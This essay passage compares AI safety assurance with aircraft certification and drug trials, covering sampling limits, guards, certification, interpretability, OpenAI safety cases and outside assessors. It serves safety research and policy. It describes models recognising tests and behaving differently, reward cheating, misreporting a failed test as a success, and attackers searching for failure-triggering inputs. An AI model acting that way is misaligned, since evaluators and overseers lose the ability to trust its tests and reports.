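Drugs are a closer comparison than aircraft on this question, because trial patients are a sample of the people who will take the drug, just as test requests are a sample of those a model will receive. Doctors can apply a trial result to new patients because human bodies work in much the same way. But nobody has an equally good reason to expect that a model that handles one kind of request safely will handle another kind safely.

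### What a million clean conversations leave open

Suppose a developer draws a million conversations at random from real use, checks them all perfectly and finds no serious failure. By the rule of three, the developer has 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three per million. At 100 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day.

Suppose the model always fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up one in 10 million conversations. There is a 90% chance that the test contained no such request. After launch, a popular new app starts sending these requests, and they rise to one in 1,000 conversations. The failure rate is now also one in 1,000, more than 300 times the limit the test seemed to establish. The test's statistics were correct only for the old mix of conversations.

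The developer can allow for some change in the inputs. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common than in the test, the failure rate can't rise more than tenfold, so the limit becomes 30 per million. But the developer has to justify the figure of ten with knowledge of how people will use the model, and the clean test doesn't provide that knowledge.

Longer tasks cause a similar problem. If the test conversations lasted ten minutes each, a customer's week-long task is as long as about 1,000 of them. Even if the risk per minute stayed the same, the limit for each task would be about three in 1,000. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that the risk per minute may not stay the same.

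The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when someone is attacking the system. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, which the clean test can't rule out. A program that tried three million random inputs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and an attacker who learned from near misses might need far fewer tries. The attacker could then reuse the input that worked and publish it for others.

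Aircraft tests don't have to allow for someone deliberately looking for a weakness, because bad weather isn't aimed at the weakest part of a wing. The nearest case in either industry is heparin, a blood thinner to which somebody apparently added a cheap substance that passed the standard test.

### Recognising a test

Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, and OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this during training, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A drug molecule can't recognise a clinical trial, but if an AI model consistently behaved differently in tests, more tests of the same kind would show only how it behaves in tests, however many were run.

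Engineered products have had this problem before. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their emissions on the road and found they were much higher.

Drug trials offer a useful precaution for testing an opaque AI system, although neither a drug nor an aircraft is a close match for one. Investigators hide from patients who is taking the drug, and developers can similarly disguise tests as ordinary use. They then have to check that the disguise works, but a model may recognise a test without giving any sign of it.

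### Ten thousand copies with one weakness

Developers now run many copies of a model together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) mentions that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem.

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure during a task. If they fail independently, there is about a 1% chance that at least one fails, and almost no chance that many do. But if they share a weakness that something they all read could trigger, there could be a one-in-a-million chance that all 10,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so testing agents one at a time can't distinguish them. The second case is harder to survive because no healthy agents remain to raise the alarm.

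The aircraft is the closer comparison. In the A320 recall, thousands of aircraft needed attention at once because they shared a design weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want regulators to encourage or require diversity in high-risk systems, so that a different kind of system checks each one. A second AI model may not be different enough, since even models from different developers make some of the same mistakes.

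### Limited release and the off switch

Drug companies test a drug on a few volunteers before running larger trials. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has adopted a similar sequence, going from research to use by its own staff and then to public release, with a safety review between stages. When a long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use.

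A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it much faster than anyone can ground a fleet or recall a drug. OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies people already have.

Releasing a system in stages helps only if each stage is large enough to prepare for the next. If a service goes from 10,000 conversations a day to 100 million, its first day of full use has as many conversations as 27 years of the limited release. Staff use can itself be dangerous too, because OpenAI's models can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

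Drugs are a closer comparison than aircraft for introducing an AI system in stages, and a hosted model is easier to withdraw than either. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo what it has already done. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on recovery where some failures are acceptable, but say this doesn't directly apply where the harm could be irreversible.

### What anyone knows about the inside

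The developer of an opaque AI system knows the model's process and its composition, as a list of numbers, but little about purpose or mechanism. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study which found that machine learning makes the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". An engineer can't point to the part of a model that carries out a particular requirement the way a reviewer can point to a line of flight code.

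A drug is the closer comparison for an opaque AI system, and heparin is a better match than lithium. Heparin's makers control its source, process it in a fixed way and test the result, although nobody can fully describe the structure of its chains. But chemists can test a batch for a known contaminant. Nobody can yet search a frontier model in the same way and show that it contains no unwanted behaviour, which is roughly what aviation's innocuity property would require.

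### Guards around an untrusted model

Researchers disagree about what to do when they can't get the missing evidence from the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective. They consider it infeasible at present to understand an AI component thoroughly, so they assume that it will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems that engineers understand.

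In an invented example, a warehouse robot's AI steers it towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and a conventional brake with a laser sensor fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the robot hits someone once in 10 million hours. To calculate that rate, engineers have to measure how often the AI fails, but they don't have to understand how it works. But if 1% of the AI's failures happen in thick dust that also blinds the laser, the rate rises to about once in 100,000 hours. The brake's designers therefore have to know what could make both systems fail at once.

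Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the model itself safe through training, internal restrictions and examination. They place the two perspectives on a spectrum, according to how much the safety argument relies on the model. They call relying on adjustments to the model "the fox guarding the henhouse". Their main objection to trusting the model is that training leaves huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

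The best argument for the trustworthiness side is that many tasks have no simple guard. A short program can check whether an AI's timetable puts two trains on the same track, but not whether its legal advice is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may itself need AI, for example to recognise a pedestrian, and that a model can cause harm by doing exactly what a user asked, such as finding a weakness in somebody's computer.

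The 2025 paper dismissed existential threats from AI as remote because it considered the technology a long way from real intelligence. Progress since then has made that a poor reason for complacency. The paper's case for external checks doesn't depend on that view, and a more capable model arguably needs such checks more.

### A certificate from sampling

Levy and Perl think regulators can certify an opaque model without looking inside it. In their scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and defines the range of inputs the certificate will cover. Statistical tools then estimate the model's failure rate within that range. The model passes if the upper limit of the estimate is no higher than the permitted rate.

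One of the tools, RoMA, starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to the input and records the model's highest confidence score for a wrong answer each time. If those scores fit a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to calculate the chance of a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs in the same category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

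The proposal's best argument is about accountability. Current AI laws require developers to manage risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Under this scheme, the authority would have to publish a numerical limit, and anyone with access to the model could repeat the test and prove the certificate wrong. A regulator could also retest an updated model without asking for details of how it works internally.

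The scheme is much less convincing when Levy and Perl use it for aviation's one-in-a-billion target. In one check on a language model, the tool estimated that the model would withstand typing errors 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is a good estimate, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Under their formula, reducing the margin of error to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion sampled inputs, or some 73,000 years at a million per second.

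Levy and Perl demonstrate their procedure on a worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, but have not yet certified a real one. They exclude attackers and inputs outside the defined range, and acknowledge that language models' scores often don't fit the bell curve when users make typing errors. The formal guarantee then no longer holds unless the authority narrows the range. They also take their target rate from an industry that adopted design analysis because it couldn't demonstrate such rates by sampling. Their approach is more promising for a narrow task with a modest target, such as sorting scanned forms with fewer than one error in 1,000.

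### Guaranteed Safe AI

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want mathematical guarantees. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the approach has three parts: a world model that describes the system's surroundings, a precise safety specification and a verifier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds related work in its Safeguarded AI programme.

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model is a set of equations for how rain and open gates change the water level, and the specification is that the water must never go over the top. Before each move, the AI has to supply a proof that the move keeps the water within the limit, and a conventional program checks the proof. The AI can be completely opaque, because an unsafe move won't have a valid proof. The check would also cover rare conditions and deliberate attacks, provided the equations allow for them.

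Bloomfield and Rushby call the idea an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere in AI, but they consider it speculative. It covers only three of the eight steps into which they divide traditional safety engineering. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking that the safety requirements are the right ones, which they consider among the hardest and most failure-prone. For example, even a perfect proof would not prevent a flood if a fallen tree jammed a gate and nobody had realised that this could happen.

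The approach is most plausible for physical systems that engineers can already model. For a general-purpose assistant, it would require equations for how the assistant's advice affects readers, and nobody knows how to write those.

### Interpretability as design evidence

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model. If they succeed, they could supply the missing explanation of what its parts are for and how they work, which would make a frontier model more like an aircraft. An engineer who understood a mechanism could then predict its behaviour under conditions that no test had covered.

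Interpretability researchers have made real progress. Anthropic says it increasingly applies its methods to real models, and has trained its model Claude to translate Claude's internal numbers into readable text. It has also reported finding a kind of workspace inside Claude that holds information missing from the model's output. A safety assessor could use such tools to look for signs of dishonest reasoning that don't appear in the final answer.

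Some researchers have also narrowed their immediate aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team turned to problems in today's models where it can test whether its methods help. A method can help without revealing anything close to a model's complete design.

Even an incomplete method could let the same tests support a stronger conclusion by raising an assessor's confidence before testing. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain dangerous mechanism, and a tool finds such mechanisms 90% of the time without false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. This result depends on the tool's 90% success rate, which researchers can measure by planting dangerous mechanisms in models, but the planted ones may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

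A warning from such a tool is also easier to use than an all-clear, because a developer can investigate it. An all-clear may rest on a partial explanation, as it did when the identical receptor in monkeys made TGN1412 look safe.

### Trials for moderate risks

None of this may be necessary for a system that can do only limited harm. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that testing alone is insufficient for anything more than everyday risks, which implies that it may be enough for everyday ones. Alex John London's case for testing medical AI on one stated use supports the same conclusion.

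Suppose a clinic wants an AI to draft appointment letters. It randomly assigns 10,000 letters to the AI and 10,000 to staff, and finds serious mistakes in 0.7% of the AI's letters and 1% of the staff's. The AI makes an estimated three fewer serious mistakes per 1,000 letters, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 5.5 fewer. This is good evidence that the AI is better at this task, and requiring an explanation of how it works before using it could cause more patients to miss appointments.

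Lee and colleagues point out that comparisons like this are common because many AI systems replace people or software that nobody certified. They add that claiming a system is "no worse than baseline" weakens the logical basis of a safety argument, which then relies more on statistics than on strict deduction.

The harder step is showing that the risk is moderate. If the clinic later lets the same AI change prescriptions, a mistake could kill someone, and the trial of appointment letters won't have measured that risk. Somebody has to work out what the system could do in its new role before deciding that a trial is enough. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS command as major, and that grade determined how closely anyone had to examine the system.

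### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a simple safety case for an AI model, the claim might be that the model can't help a novice break into a bank's computers. The evidence would be test results, and the argument would be the reasons those results support the claim. Those reasons matter because a model may fail a test for lack of the right tools and succeed once somebody supplies them.

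OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) contains early guidelines. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as aviation's will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

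卜 describes how the reviews should work. The documents cover training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause all affected training immediately.

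OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It covers development from training to public release, and the protections it describes are model alignment, isolated computing environments, systems that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring.

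This is fairly close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. In 2024 they found no mention of guards or defence in depth in any of the company or government frameworks they examined. But a useful product can't stay isolated, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment once staff and the public start using it. The strongest conventional barriers therefore apply when the fewest people are exposed.

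### Hazard analysis, traceability and batch control

OpenAI's practice includes part of a hazard analysis. Its *Preparedness Framework* grades models by how much harm their capabilities could do, and the dissenting report could expose a danger that the training team overlooked. An aircraft-style analysis would also go through each function of the deployed product. For a coding assistant, engineers would ask what happens if it deletes the wrong files, reports a failed test as a success or copies a password into a public document, and then set a limit on how often each failure could happen. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached the critical level.

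Traceability has no real equivalent for AI systems yet. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what its agents do, so investigators can work back from a harmful action to the events before it. These records are closer to an aircraft's flight recorder than to links between requirements and code. A developer can link a written rule to the training examples meant to teach it and the tests meant to check it, but can't show which parts of the model carry out the rule or that the rest do nothing harmful. Zietsman proposes applying aviation's standards to the written instructions that govern an AI system. Reviewers could then find a rule that has no test, although the model might still not follow the rule.

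Batch control transfers best to AI. A developer can confirm in seconds that two copies of a model are identical, which no drug company can do with two tablets. Controlling what goes into the next model is harder. OpenAI's guidelines call for reviews of training data and for agents that find and repair faulty training exercises, such as one where a model can get a high score by cheating. Drug companies check raw materials for the same reason. But a drug company wants the next batch to match the last one, while an AI developer wants the next model to be more capable, so test results for the old model are much weaker evidence about the new one.

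### What outside assessors can see and decide

Aircraft and drug regulators can demand an applicant's evidence and refuse approval. OpenAI has started to let outsiders see more of its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings.

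In aviation, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees make findings on its behalf. OpenAI is doing roughly the opposite by bringing outside assessors into the company, who should find it easier than employees would to criticise what they see. But under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders decide on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. The assessors can publish a worrying result, but they don't issue a certificate that they could withhold.

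The US government has a limited role. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. Participating developers give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. Even then, the tests would measure how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack, and a regulator would need other evidence to judge how likely that damage was.
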